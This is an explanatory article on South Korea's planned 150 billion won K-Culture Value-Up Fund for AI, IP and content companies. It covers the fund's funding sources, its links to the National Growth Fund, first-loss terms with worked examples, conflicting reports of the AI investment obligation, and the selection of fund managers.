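# South Korea's $108 million fund for AI and K-culture

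## What did South Korea announce in July 2026?

On 22 July 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism and its financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, jointly announced plans for the K-Culture Value-Up Fund. The fund would invest in companies that make or sell popular culture, including music, games, film, television and webtoons (comics drawn for reading on a phone). It would total 150 billion won (about $108 million), with 80 billion won from public sources and at least 70 billion won from private investors.

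That day the two bodies published a call for fund managers, the private firms that raise the rest of such a fund's money and decide what to buy with it, so the 150 billion won was a target. In *문체부·금융위, 1500억원 규모 'K컬처 밸류업 펀드' 조성*, 송 (2026) reported for the business daily Etoday that firms had until 12 August to send in proposals and that the winners were due in September.

The plan combines two funds under one name. The larger, of 100 billion won, is for artificial intelligence (AI) and intellectual property (IP), meaning legal rights in a work, character or story. According to 송, it may invest in Korean companies that use AI to plan or produce content, and in companies that build a K-culture business on the rights to games, video or music. A firm that owns a popular game character and wants to turn it into a stage musical would seem to qualify without using any AI. The smaller fund, called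 "content innovation", has 50 billion won for companies that produce or distribute content. Each fund's manager must invest a minimum share of the money in the purposes the state has named.

English-language coverage stressed the AI. Lee's Korea Times report, *Korea bets $108 mil. on AI to fuel next wave of K-culture* (2026), put it in the headline, though the article describes both parts. Another source of confusion is the National Growth Fund, a far larger programme whose size begins with the same digits. BizHanKook's *150 Billion Won ‘National Growth Fund’ to be Created to Foster K-Culture* (2026) conflated the two names. The Financial Services Commission launched the National Growth Fund on 11 December 2025 to finance high-tech strategic industries with 150 trillion won over five years (*National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy*, 2025). That is a thousand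 times the planned size of the Value-Up Fund. Culture became eligible for the programme only after a government decree was changed in November 2025, as Asia Business Daily reported in *150 Trillion Won National Growth Fund to Support Cultural Content Industry*. The Value-Up Fund is the first ministry fund to receive money from the programme.

### How a fund of this kind works

Unlike a grant, which does not have to be repaid, an investment fund aims to get back more than it puts in. It usually buys shares in a company or a claim on the income of a single project, such as a film, and loses money if the company or project fails. A content company that takes the fund's money therefore gives up part of its future earnings, and the fund's manager has little reason to back a work that looks admirable but unlikely to sell.

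A policy fund is an investment fund that the state seeds with public money to attract private money for a purpose it has chosen. In an earlier 120 billion won fund for games, the culture ministry put in 60 billion won, the games company Nexon 58.8 billion and the fund manager 1.2 billion, or 1 percent, according to Herald Business' *Largest-ever sub-fund under the Culture Account of the Korea Fund of Funds*. Investors call the private half matching capital, which the manager has to find alongside the public contribution.

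In the Value-Up Fund's AI and IP part, too, half of the 100 billion won must come from private investors. Financial News' *'KRW 150 Billion K-Culture' Three-Way Race Between Nautic, Midas and Saehan* (2026) named the ability to raise that money and experience investing in K-culture among the factors likely to decide who wins the job.

Public money often reaches such funds through a master fund, or fund of funds, which invests in other funds and leaves their managers to choose the companies. In the Value-Up Fund, Korea Growth Investment Corporation runs the master fund for the government's money, and the managers below it pick the webtoon studios or game developers that will receive investment. The culture ministry and the Ministry of Science and ICT chose the same model for an earlier scheme, the K-Content and Media Strategy Fund. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Launch 'K-Content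 and Media Strategy Fund'* reports that the ministries announced a plan to select an outside firm to run that scheme's master fund.

IP can be valuable to an investor because one work can be licensed for several products. For example, a small company that owns the rights to a webtoon about a detective might license them to a studio for a television series, a developer for a mobile game, and a manufacturer for mugs with the detective's face. Each licensee would pay a fee or a share of sales. An investor with shares in the company could gain from all of these deals, while someone who financed only the series would earn only from the series, unless the contract granted more.

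### The reasons officials gave

The ministries' first reason was that most earlier public funds for culture held about 50 billion won each, which officials considered too little to back expensive productions. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Establish 150 Billion Won K-Culture Fund... Expanding Large-Scale Content Investment* described the new fund as three times the previous size, but that is true only of its two parts combined. The content innovation part, at 50 billion won, is no bigger than the earlier funds, while the AI and IP part is twice their size. By the ministries' reasoning, only the AI and IP part makes larger single investments easier, though producers of expensive films or games can apply to it if they use AI or hold suitable rights.

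They also argued that one work now earns money in several industries. Webtoons and games become television dramas, films and stage shows, and a hit can draw tourists to Korea and sell Korean consumer goods abroad. This is mainly a reason to invest in IP. It also suggests why a government might fund work that private investors would avoid. When a drama leads viewers to buy Korean face cream, the cosmetics company makes the profit and the drama's backers usually get none of it. Neither reason depends on AI, and the officials said little in their published remarks about what AI in particular would contribute.

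For the financial regulator, the Value-Up Fund is partly a trial of joint investment, a method it hopes to use well outside culture. Son Young-chae, who heads the regulator's National Growth Fund task force, told reporters that the programme would keep adding money to other ministries' funds so that they could make bigger investments. Kim Kyung-hwa, the culture ministry's director general for cultural industry policy, called the Value-Up Fund a starting point for such joint investment.

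### What K-culture covers, and how large it is

K-culture has no settled definition. In the narrow sense it means content, such as music, games, television, film, webtoons and publishing. *K컬처의 산업적 성장과 글로벌 확산 전략* (심, 2026), a report for the business federation FKI, puts content at the centre of a broader category that includes beauty products, food and tourism, on the grounds that Korean entertainment creates some of the demand for them. The export figure is almost five times larger under the broad definition than under the narrow one.

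By the narrow count, Korean content companies had sales of about 161 trillion won in 2025, up 2.6 percent from 2024, and exports of $14.9 billion, up 5.9 percent. The industry employed 693,090 people. 심 took these figures from the Korea Creative Content Agency, the state body that promotes and measures the industry, and estimated Korea's share of the world content market at 3.24 percent.

Games dominate the exports, followed by music, according to 이데일리's *한류 콘텐츠 수출, 연간 149억 달러 규모…1위 게임·2위 음악* (2026). *148억8000만 달러 수출 목표 내세운 게임협회 "글로벌 성과 위해 세액공제 필요"* (곽, 2026) reports an industry council's breakdown, which shows wide gaps between the categories.

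| Type of content | Exports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Games | $8.6 billion |
| Music | $2.39 billion |
| Broadcasting and video | $1.35 billion |
| Information services | $910 million |
| Characters | $520 million |
| Publishing | $390 million |
| Webtoons | $260 million |
| Content software and services | $220 million |
| Advertising | $120 million |
| Animation | $110 million |
| Film | $50 million |

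Film brought in about a third of one percent of the total, and webtoons less than 2 percent. Direct exports understate a webtoon's value if a studio later turns it into a successful series, because the series counts as video. The ministries' argument that one work can earn money in several industries depends on this kind of income, which a table by genre cannot show separately.

Under the broad definition, K-culture exports came to $71.8 billion in 2025. That is close to the $72.0 billion Korea earned from cars, its second-largest export after semiconductors, according to Asia Business Daily's *Press Conference Marking the First Anniversary of the Sovereign Government Launch*. Content makes up only about a fifth of the K-culture total, and the rest comes from what the ministry calls lifestyle industries.

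### The targets for 2030

The government's current targets use the wide count. On 28 May 2026 the culture minister, Chae Hwi-young, raised the 2030 target for the K-culture market from 300 trillion won to 400 trillion, and the export target from $35 billion to $110 billion. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ministry redefines 'K-culture,' adds 100 trillion won to sector's target market size*, the ministry also changed what it counts, adding exports of food, beauty products and fashion and removing e-commerce sales and overlaps between sectors. Chae reasoned that foreigners buy these goods because K-culture has made them want them. Outlook Respawn noted that the new total also includes spending by foreign tourists, and judged that the target rose partly because the definition changed.

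Under the new definition, the market was already worth 274 trillion won, more than 90 percent of the old 2030 goal. The higher goals still require growth of 7.86 percent a year in the market and 8.91 percent a year in exports over five years, according to 곽 (2026) in *"지금처럼 하면 K-컬처 400조 불가"…게임 세액공제·지원 확대 촉구*.

Two other sets of targets cover content alone, and only one is the government's. The culture ministry's June 2024 plan aimed for 200 trillion won in sales and $25 billion in exports by 2027, according to *韓国コンテンツ産業の現在地を語る* (2026) from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. Exports would have to grow by nearly 30 percent a year from their 2025 level to meet that target, about five times the latest rate. In September 2026 a council of 11 trade associations set its own goals for 2030, which news reports often print beside the official ones.

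| Measure | 2025 | Target | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-culture market, wide count | 274 trillion won | 400 trillion won by 2030 | Government, May 2026 |
| K-culture exports, wide count | $71.8 billion | $110 billion by 2030 | Government, May 2026 |
| Content sales | 161.5 trillion won | 200 trillion won by 2027 | Government, June 2024 |
| Content exports | $14.9 billion | $25 billion by 2027 | Government, June 2024 |
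| Content sales | 161.5 trillion won | 220 trillion won by 2030 | Industry council, September 2026 |
| Content exports | $14.9 billion | $27 billion by 2030 | Industry council, September 2026 |

The Korea Creative Content Agency projects that if policy and budgets stay as they are, content sales will reach 205.9 trillion won in 2030 and exports will reach $18.7 billion. If the government raises content budgets by 10 percent every year, the agency projects sales of 215.3 trillion won and exports of $19.18 billion, according to DigitalToday's Lee (2026), in *K-コンテンツ産業協議会、2030年売上高220兆ウォンへ 税制・金融・法制改革を提言*. The budget increases would therefore add about half a billion dollars to exports, while the council's goal is more than $8 billion above the baseline. The council had an interest in this result because it used the projection to argue for tax credits and legal changes as well as more money, but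 the state agency produced the model. The model projects the effect of budgets in general and does not test a fund that takes stakes in companies.

### Why the fund is worth both $108 million and $102 million

The fund's size in won is the same in every report, but the dollar figures differ because news outlets used different exchange rates. The Korea Times figure of $108 million implies about 1,389 won to the dollar. Two days later, Outlook Respawn's *South Korea Launches $102M State Fund for AI and Cultural Exports* (2026) gave a lower figure, using a rate of about 1,471.

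Exchange-rate movements cannot explain all of the spread. When the ministry announced its new targets in May, *Korea sets sights on W400tr K-culture market, $110b exports by 2030* (Park, 2026) and Korea JoongAng Daily converted sums from the same press conference at rates about 10 percent apart, so at least one of them probably used an old rate. At the December rate in The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026), the fund would have been worth $113 million.

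| Report | Conversion it printed | Won per dollar | 150 billion won at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, May 2026 | 400 trillion won = $265 billion | 1,509 | $99 million |
| Korea JoongAng Daily, May 2026 | 300 trillion won = $219 billion | 1,370 | $110 million |
| Korea Times, July 2026 | 150 billion won = $108 million | 1,389 | $108 million |
| Outlook Respawn, July 2026 | 150 billion won = $102 million | 1,471 | $102 million |
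| The Korea Herald, December 2026 | 10 trillion won = $7.55 billion | 1,325 | $113 million |

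## Whose money is it, and who bears the losses?

The culture ministry's budget provides 50 billion of the Value-Up Fund's 80 billion won in public money. The other 30 billion comes from the state-owned Korea Development Bank and the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, a public fund held at the bank. Press reports give only a combined figure for these two sources.

All the public money passes through the master fund at Korea Growth Investment Corporation. According to Financial News, the corporation will commit 50 billion won to the manager of the AI and IP part and 30 billion to the manager of the content innovation part. When the managers sell the stakes they bought, the proceeds return to the investors through the same chain.

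| Part of the fund | Public money | Private money (minimum) | Total | Total per won of public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and IP | 50 billion won | 50 billion won | 100 billion won | 2.0 |
| Content innovation | 30 billion won | 20 billion won | 50 billion won | 1.67 |
| Whole fund | 80 billion won | 70 billion won | 150 billion won | 1.875 |

Press reports do not link each source of money to a part of the fund, even though the ministry's 50 billion won matches the amount for the AI and IP part and the bank's 30 billion matches the amount for the content part. The corporation may pool the two contributions.

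The state provides 60 percent of the content innovation part and 50 percent of the AI and IP part. The public share is also 60 percent in the ministry's existing culture and film funds, according to 최 (2026), *K콘텐츠펀드 수익률 '마이너스'에도 내년 정부 예산 32% 증액...운영개선 방안 마련 시급*. The content innovation part therefore closely resembles what the ministry was already doing, in both size and public share.

The plan looks more generous if only the ministry's money is counted, because 50 billion won becomes 150 billion. But of the two won added to each ministry won, 0.6 is also public money. Other Korean schemes aim to attract far more private capital. The government's share of the LP Growth Fund, a venture scheme of about 1 trillion won, is only 20 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pension Funds and Financial Sector Commit 340 Billion Won*. That works out at five won in total for each public won.

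These ratios are only planned. A manager who cannot find the matching capital may have to give up the job, as happened with one earlier culture fund. Even if the manager raises the full 70 billion won, it would be unclear how much of it investors would have put into content companies anyway.

### The National Growth Fund

The 30 billion won ties the Value-Up Fund to the National Growth Fund, which some English-language reports, including The Korea Herald's, call the Public Growth Fund. The 150 trillion won programme is more a financing plan than a single fund. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund supplies 75 trillion won, and banks, pension funds, companies and individuals are supposed to supply the other half.

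The public half is mostly borrowed through bonds that the government guarantees, so bondholders get their money back even if the companies that receive the money fail. The Korea Development Bank contributes enough to cover the interest, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025). For 2026, the government asked the National Assembly to guarantee 15 trillion won of these bonds and set aside another 1 trillion won in its budget proposal.

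The culture ministry does not have to repay its 50 billion won, whereas the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund must repay its bondholders. That might make the bank the more cautious of the two public investors. If the losses were large enough, though, the guarantee would leave taxpayers to pay.

Several bodies share control of the programme. A ministerial meeting chaired by the deputy prime minister coordinates the ministries, and a strategy committee of public and private experts advises but does not choose investments. Decisions pass through an investment committee and a fund management committee. The fund management committee, which has up to nine members from finance, economics and industry, sets the basic policy. A secretariat at the Korea Development Bank handles administration.

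At the launch, the Financial Services Commission split the 150 trillion won into 50 trillion for infrastructure, 50 trillion for low-interest loans, 35 trillion for indirect investment and 15 trillion for direct investment. The programme makes direct investments by buying stakes in companies itself, and indirect ones by putting money into funds whose private managers choose the companies. The Value-Up Fund is an indirect investment, and the programme's 30 billion won in it is less than 0.1% of the 35 trillion.

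Most of the indirect money follows a different route from the Value-Up Fund's. The Korea Development Bank has hired a private firm, Shinhan Asset Management, to run a master fund (Asia Business Daily, *Shinhan Asset Management Completes Selection of Sub-Fund Managers*, 2026). In May 2026 the bank and Shinhan picked the first 11 managers, whose funds were to total 2.44 trillion won (Asia Business Daily, *National Growth Fund Indirect Investment GPs Finalized*). In the category for new and small managers, 75 billion won from the master fund was meant to produce funds of 150 billion won (Song, *Shinhan Asset Management selected as sub-fund manager for National Growth Fund*, 2026). The AI and IP part of the Value-Up Fund has the same two-to-one ratio.

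By early December, 17 of the programme's funds had raised 7.18 trillion won, 89 percent more than the target for the year, according to 박 (2026), in *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화*. These were blind funds, in which investors commit money before the managers choose any companies. But the funds are mainly for industries such as AI and semiconductors, and investors who are happy to back chips alongside the state may be less willing to back television dramas.

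### How culture became eligible

When the regulator presented the programme in September 2025, the law did not yet allow it to finance culture. Officials said it would invest in games and other content once ministries had agreed on a change to the enforcement decree of the Korea Development Bank Act, which lists the industries that the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund may support.

The cabinet approved an amendment that November, adding cultural content and the supply of key minerals to the ten fields already on the list. It took effect on 10 December, the day before the programme's launch. Asia Business Daily reported that, according to the regulator, the money could now go to films, performances and buildings such as K-pop concert venues. The decree reserves no money for culture, so content companies and concert halls compete with battery plants and data centres for the same 150 trillion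 won.

The Value-Up Fund, which officials describe as a first, is new in that the National Growth Fund put money into a ministry's policy fund in July instead of setting up a separate one. The ministry had already run culture funds for years, and the National Growth Fund had chosen managers for its own funds in May. The programme can use an existing master fund and selection process, but it has to accept a purpose that the ministry helped to set.

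### First losses, fees and profit shares

Investors in an ordinary fund share its losses in proportion to what they put in. If one investor takes a first-loss position, that investor (called the "subordinated" investor) absorbs losses up to an agreed amount, and the others lose money only if losses exceed that amount.

Korean policy funds often use public money to absorb losses first. In the National Growth Fund, the 1 trillion won from the 2026 budget has this role. The Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) extends the approach to risky or slow projects, where the public portion is subordinated. The programme also has a fund for ordinary savers, in which the state absorbs the first losses, up to 20 percent. Digital Today noted that savers can still lose part of their principal.

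The culture ministry takes a similar approach. In May 2026 it planned to raise the "priority loss coverage" in the Korea Fund of Funds, the master fund that contains its Culture Account, from 15 to 20 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism Discusses Policy Directions* (2026). The article gives no base for the percentage. In a 100 billion won fund that is half public, 20 percent would be 20 billion won if the base were the whole fund, but 10 billion if it were only the public contribution.

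The Value-Up Fund's own terms are harder to establish. Press reports of the July call mention no first-loss position, management fee or profit share, but such terms normally appear in the documents for prospective managers. A first-loss layer would not be surprising, given what both public sponsors do elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the ministry's money and the bank's would rank equally. In the National Growth Fund, budget money takes losses before borrowed money. If the Value-Up Fund did the same, the ministry would lose its 50 billion won before the bank lost anything.

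Fees also affect how gains and losses are divided. A manager usually earns an annual management fee, based on the fund's size, and a share of any profit, called a performance fee or carried interest. The state can adjust both to attract managers. KoreaTechDesk reported that incentives in the Startup Korea Fund, a government venture scheme, included up to half a percentage point more on the management fee and up to 10 points more on the performance fee.

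Suppose, for illustration, that the manager of a 100 billion won fund receives an annual fee of 2 percent of the fund, plus 20 percent of any profit. Suppose also that it put in 1 percent of the capital, as the manager of the earlier fund with Nexon did. If the fund made a profit of 30 billion won, the manager would earn 6 billion in performance fees. If the fund lost 30 billion and investors shared the loss in proportion to their stakes, the manager would lose 300 million won of its own money and still collect 2 billion won in fees each year. These terms give the manager more reason to seek large gains than to fear losses, although a bad record would make its next fund harder to raise.

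### What a first-loss layer changes

The next example is also hypothetical. It ignores fees and does not use the Value-Up Fund's actual terms. The state and private investors each put 50 billion won into a 100 billion won fund, the same proportions as in the AI and IP part. The fund loses 30 billion won.

Without a first-loss layer, each side loses 15 billion won, or 30 percent of what it put in.

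If 20 billion of the state's 50 billion won absorbs losses first, the state alone bears the first 20 billion of a 30 billion won loss. The state and private investors split the other 10 billion in proportion to their remaining capital, which is 30 billion won of public money and 50 billion of private money. The state loses another 3.75 billion won, bringing its total loss to 23.75 billion, almost half its money. Private investors lose 6.25 billion won, or 12.5 percent of theirs.

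| Loss to the fund | State's loss, no layer | Private loss, no layer | State's loss, with layer | Private loss, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion won | 5 billion | 5 billion | 10 billion | 0 |
| 20 billion won | 10 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion | 0 |
| 30 billion won | 15 billion | 15 billion | 23.75 billion | 6.25 billion |
| 60 billion won | 30 billion | 30 billion | 35 billion | 25 billion |
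| 100 billion won | 50 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |

The layer helps private investors most when the fund loses exactly 20 billion won, because they lose nothing instead of the 10 billion won they would lose without it. The benefit shrinks as losses grow beyond that point and disappears if the fund loses everything, so the layer offers little protection against very large losses.

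Gains are still split equally unless the contract changes this, so if the fund gains 30 billion won, each side receives 15 billion. If a gain of 30 billion and a loss of 30 billion are equally likely, both sides expect to break even without the layer. With it, private investors expect to gain about 4.4 billion won and the state expects to lose the same amount. The layer transfers expected value from the state to private investors without improving the fund's investments.

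### Is the protection worth its price?

Supporters see that transfer as the fund's purpose. Banks and pension funds have to answer for losses, and content is a risky business in which a few hits pay for many failures. Private investors who would refuse to invest on the same terms as the state might accept more favorable ones. If the investment also creates benefits that the fund cannot collect, such as extra cosmetics sales after a successful drama, a subsidy of a few billion won could be good value for the country.

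First-loss terms can also lead to lighter regulation. In *Capital Market Rules Change Proposed for Establishing Regulations on Business Development Companies* (2025), the Financial Services Commission proposed more freedom for public funds of funds that invest mainly in funds where the government takes losses first, partly because it considered their investors better protected.

Another argument is that the state can put in less money at the start. The Startup Korea Fund was designed to cut the public share from around 50 percent to about 30 percent while offering private investors priority loss coverage, according to Asia Business Daily's *Private-Led Venture Investment Launches 2 Trillion Won 'Startup Korea Fund' Creation Initiative*. A smaller contribution lowers the most that the state can lose, but covering losses first can make it lose more in an ordinary bad year for the fund. In the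 example above, if the fund lost 30 billion won, a state that contributed 30 billion, with 20 billion of it in the first-loss layer, would lose 21.25 billion. A state that contributed 50 billion on equal terms would lose 15 billion.

There is some evidence that funds with loss protection sell. *Why young Koreans are less interested in $420 mil. state-backed equity fund* (Lee, 2026) reported that Shinhan Bank sold its whole quota of the National Growth Fund's retail fund on 22 May 2026, the first day savers could buy it. But Korean share trading was unusually heavy that spring, so it is hard to know how much of the demand came from the loss protection rather than enthusiasm for shares. Savers' demand for a fund of technology companies is also a doubtful guide to how institutions will view webtoon studios.

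The main objection is that the public carries the risk while others share the gain. This objection is especially strong in culture, where losses have been common. Most categories of the ministry's culture and film funds that closed between 2022 and 2026 lost money, according to National Assembly Budget Office figures that 최 reported. A first-loss layer in such a fund is therefore likely to be used. Protection may also make private investors less careful. One reason to bring them in is that people with their own money at stake should ask hard questions about weak projects, but they have less reason to ask when the state absorbs the first losses.

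The state could ask for more of the profit in return, but only up to a point. In the even bet above, the state would need 23.75 billion of a 30 billion won gain to break even on average. Private investors would then stand to gain or lose 6.25 billion won, which would remove the incentive the layer was meant to create. When an investment is an even bet, any terms that attract private investors by improving their odds must cost the state money. Both sides can expect to gain from an investment with good prospects, but that kind of investment needs protection least.

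Publishing results is a cheaper safeguard. According to Asia Business Daily's *National Participation Growth Fund to Award Extra Points to Top Managers*, managers in the National Growth Fund's retail fund must disclose the investments and returns of each of its subfunds, and those who do well earn extra points when they apply to run later policy funds backed by the Korea Development Bank. A similar rule for the Value-Up Fund would let the public see what its 80 billion won had bought, regardless of which investors take the first losses.

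## How much of the money must go to AI?

Published accounts of the fund's rules mention no sum for AI alone. BizHanKook, citing the ministry, says the 100 billion won part is for companies that use AI "or" build on IP, so its manager could spend all of it on IP and stay within the stated purpose. 이데일리's *국민성장펀드, K-컬처 키운다…1500억 밸류업 펀드 조성* (2026) lists AI content, IP and content companies together as targets of the full 150 billion won.

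The law does not require any AI either. Under the decree change that Asia Business Daily reported, the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund can help pay for a period drama made without AI.

The reports don't mention a maximum either. Content companies that use AI can also seek money from the content innovation part, so both managers could back only companies that use AI. At its planned size of 150 billion won, the fund could therefore put anywhere from nothing to the headline's full $108 million into such companies.

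### Conflicting reports of the obligation

News reports from the week of the announcement disagree about the managers' investment obligation, which is the minimum share of the money they must invest in the purpose the state chose.

Lee's Korea Times report gives a requirement only for the AI and IP part, which must invest at least 25 percent in companies that apply AI to content creation or adapt IP across music, games and video. Asia Business Daily reported instead that both parts must invest 15 to 25 percent of their total capital "in the content field", a description that does not mention AI.

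Outlook Respawn repeated the 15 to 25 percent range two days later and reported that it was more than double the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund's existing "contribution ratio". That term presumably means the share of a fund's capital that this public fund normally supplies. The comparison makes most sense if the 15 to 25 percent is likewise the state lenders' share of each part. The Korea Development Bank and the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund are providing 30 billion of the 150 billion won, or 20 percent, which is the middle of the range.

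The table converts each version at the Korea Times rate of about 1,389 won to the dollar.

| Version of the rule | Minimum spending | Purpose | Reserved for AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent of the AI and IP part (Lee) | 25 billion won ($18 million) | Companies using AI or adapting IP | 0 |
| 15 to 25 percent of both parts (Asia Business Daily) | 22.5 to 37.5 billion won ($16 million to $27 million) | Content of any kind | 0 |
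| 15 to 25 percent is the state lenders' share (suggested by Outlook Respawn) | None given | None given | 0 |

Reading the percentages as the lenders' share would help explain some oddities in the coverage. The Korean word *chulja* means putting capital into a fund, and a translator can easily turn it into "invest". Asia Business Daily also wrote that the requirement would expand support through policy finance, which a larger contribution from state lenders would do but a rule about what managers buy would not. And if the range were a spending rule, the content innovation manager could put at least three quarters of the money outside content, which would be strange in a fund for content companies.

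However, if the lenders supplied 15 percent of one part and 25 percent of the other, they would pay either 27.5 billion or 32.5 billion won, depending on which part got the higher share. They would pay the announced 30 billion if they supplied 20 percent of each part. Lee's version is also hard to explain as a mistranslation, because it applies a single figure to one part and names the companies that qualify. According to a note under the article, the newspaper used generative AI in producing it, which is a small reason for caution about the exact wording.

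Lee and Asia Business Daily may have described the same rule. If the rule required 25 percent for the AI and IP part and 15 percent for the content innovation part, both reports would be roughly right, and the two managers together would have to invest 32.5 billion won in AI. Only the terms in Korea Growth Investment Corporation's call for proposals can settle the question, so the 25 billion won is best treated as one newspaper's figure.

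### How 25 percent compares with other funds

A 25 percent obligation would be low for a Korean policy fund. The organisers of one earlier culture fund planned to put more than 60 percent of its committed money into early-stage production and sectors that investors had neglected, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Venture Investment Fund' Raises Record 200.1 Billion Won*. The National Growth Fund's regional fund must invest at least 60 percent in local companies, as The Asia Business Daily's *Establishing a Growth Company Discovery Council* reported. Business development companies, a type of fund that backs young firms, must also keep at least 60 percent of their assets in their main targets under the Financial Services Commission's *Revised Rules on BDCs for Promoting Investment in Venture Businesses* (2026).

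At 60 percent, the manager of the AI and IP part would have to put 60 billion won (about $43 million) into companies that use AI or build on IP. Officials may have set a lower minimum to make the fund more attractive to private investors. But the gap is also a reason to doubt that the 15 to 25 percent was ever a spending rule. If it wasn't, the managers probably have to meet some other minimum that the news reports leave out.

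The sum also depends on what the percentage applies to. The 100 billion won is a minimum size, and under a 25 percent rule, a manager who raised 120 billion would have to put 30 billion into AI. If the rule counted only money invested, and the manager invested 80 billion, the requirement would fall to 20 billion.

### What a manager could buy

The obligation might do little to restrict a manager. Saehan Venture Capital, which later competed to run the AI and IP part, put 42.5 billion won into The Black Label, the agency that represents the singer Rosé, according to Financial News. A K-pop agency earns much of its income from recordings and from its artists' names and images, so it would probably qualify as a business built on music IP. One deal of that size would more than cover Lee's 25 billion won, even if the agency used no AI.

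Saehan also invested 23.3 billion won in Scatter Lab, which runs Zeta, a platform built around AI characters. That investment alone would cover 93 percent of the obligation. Saehan made more than three times its money on each of the two companies, so a manager with no such obligation would still have had good reason to invest in both.

A manager who preferred smaller deals could satisfy the 25 billion won rule with five investments of the average size in earlier policy funds. That average was about 5 billion to 6 billion won, according to Kim, an official or expert quoted in an Asia Business Daily article on the National Growth Fund. All five could be webtoon adaptations by studios that draw everything by hand. Lee's report gives a rule only for the first 25 billion won, so it is unclear what the manager could do with the other 75 billion won.

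Under Asia Business Daily's version, the obligation would be even easier to meet. The AI and IP manager would have to invest 15 billion to 25 billion won in content, and the content innovation manager 7.5 billion to 12.5 billion. An ordinary television series would count towards either sum. If the percentages are the lenders' share, they don't limit the managers, who would have to follow only the general description of eligible companies and any minimum in the call for proposals.

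Even if the manager invested the full 25 billion won in companies that use AI, the amount would be modest beside the ministry's other spending. One of the ministry's annual budget plans included 23.8 billion won to support AI content production, about three times the previous year's amount, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Culture to Expand K-Content Investment*. A fund usually invests over several years, so the 25 billion won would come to less per year than that budget line.

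### What counts as using AI

Press reports give no test for whether a company uses AI. BizHanKook refers to using AI technology "for content planning and production", which could include a studio's writers asking a chatbot for plot ideas. Writing and image tools are now so cheap that almost any content company could meet that test within a week. A stricter test might be based on whether the company could make its product without AI, or on the share of its costs that goes on AI.

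Scatter Lab would meet almost any version of the AI requirement, because customers come to Zeta to talk to AI characters. The case is harder for TIME EDUCATION, an education content company that Nautic Investment, another contender, bought in 2025. Nautic is working to introduce AI there, according to Financial News, so a reviewer would have to decide whether planned use is enough and whether lessons are K-culture. BizHanKook reported that the fund would invest in AI "content and technology", but its list of eligible companies covers those that use AI in their own productions. A company that sells AI tools to studios, such as dubbing software for drama producers, might not qualify.

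Even a clear definition would not show how much of the money is spent on AI. Suppose an animation studio receives 10 billion won from the fund and spends 200 million of it on image-generation software. The manager could report 10 billion won of investment in a company that uses AI, fifty times what the studio spent on the software. The rest might reasonably pay for animators, voice actors and marketing.

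Korea Growth Investment Corporation operates the master fund, so it is the obvious body to check the deals. In such funds, the manager normally classifies each deal and reports it to the investors. The state may have little influence by then. After the government chose the managers of earlier policy funds, it found it hard to influence where they invested, according to The Asia Business Daily's article on the National Growth Fund. Managers prioritized returns and the chance of recovering their money, and their investments became smaller and shorter-term. A vague definition would make it even harder for the corporation to object to a deal.

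### Should the rule be stricter?

A loose rule lets the manager invest where the good deals are. If the state insisted on AI companies, the manager would have to buy them even when few were for sale or their prices were too high, and some firms would relabel themselves as AI companies to attract the money. The manager of the AI and IP part must also raise 50 billion won from private investors, who may not want a narrow mandate. The ministry's older funds offer some support for flexibility, since games were one of only two fields that made money in the budget office figures that 최 reported. A manager who could move money into games might have avoided losses elsewhere, though it is easy to pick the winning field in hindsight.

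Loose rules do not guarantee private money, however. The K-Content and Media Strategy Fund let private investors back large IP-based productions "without operational restrictions", according to The Asia Business Daily. The government hoped to raise 600 billion won for it in the first year, but had raised only 200 billion when the newspaper published *The Government's Bold Promise to Raise 600 Billion Won Content Fund*. The article attributed the shortfall to a fall in private investment, which changing the investment rules would not have fixed.

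The argument for a strict rule is that public money should finance companies that private investors would not. A manager free to buy whatever looks most profitable will tend to choose companies that would have found private money anyway, such as successful K-pop agencies. A required minimum for AI is one of the few ways the state can direct the money elsewhere after handing over control. It also gives the public a way to judge the fund, which could otherwise buy no AI companies without missing any target for AI.

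The ministry previously planned a 20 billion won animation fund that would invest across the field but had to put a set proportion into animated films for cinemas, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Culture Establishes 600 Billion Won K-Content Fund*. The Value-Up Fund could work the same way. For instance, the state might reserve 10 billion won for companies whose products depend on AI and let the manager divide the rest between AI and IP.

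Even that would be worthwhile only if such companies lack capital, and officials have published little evidence that they do. Scatter Lab found a large investor in 2021, long before this fund existed. Officials mainly want the fund to make larger investments and support works that earn money in several industries, and a loose rule suits those aims better than a strict one. On those grounds, the weak obligation is defensible, but the headline is misleading.

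The ministry's proposed budget for 2027 makes that defence harder. It includes 60 billion won for another Value-Up Fund, with a planned size of 100 billion won, according to Financial News' *MCST Allocates Record-High 240.6 Billion Won for Cultural Technology* (2026). That contribution makes up a quarter of the record 240.6 billion won that the ministry counts as spending on "cultural technology". The National Assembly still has to approve the budget, and the fund's size may change. If the new fund kept the same eligibility rules, the ministry could count the money as technology spending even if the manager invested it in a music agency with almost no technology.

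## Who will invest the money, and how far has the fund got?

As of early December 2026, no winner had been made public for either part of the Value-Up Fund. The last confirmed stage was on 3 September, when Financial News reported a shortlist of three firms for the AI and IP part. The winner of that part will control two thirds of the planned money.

### From the call to the shortlist

Applicants had three weeks to prepare after the call on 22 July. They could submit proposals only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 12 August, according to BizHanKook. Korea Growth Investment Corporation then shortlisted three firms for the AI and IP part. They were to give presentations later in September, and the corporation would then pick one. It planned to choose a single manager for the content innovation part separately, and news reports have not named any candidates.

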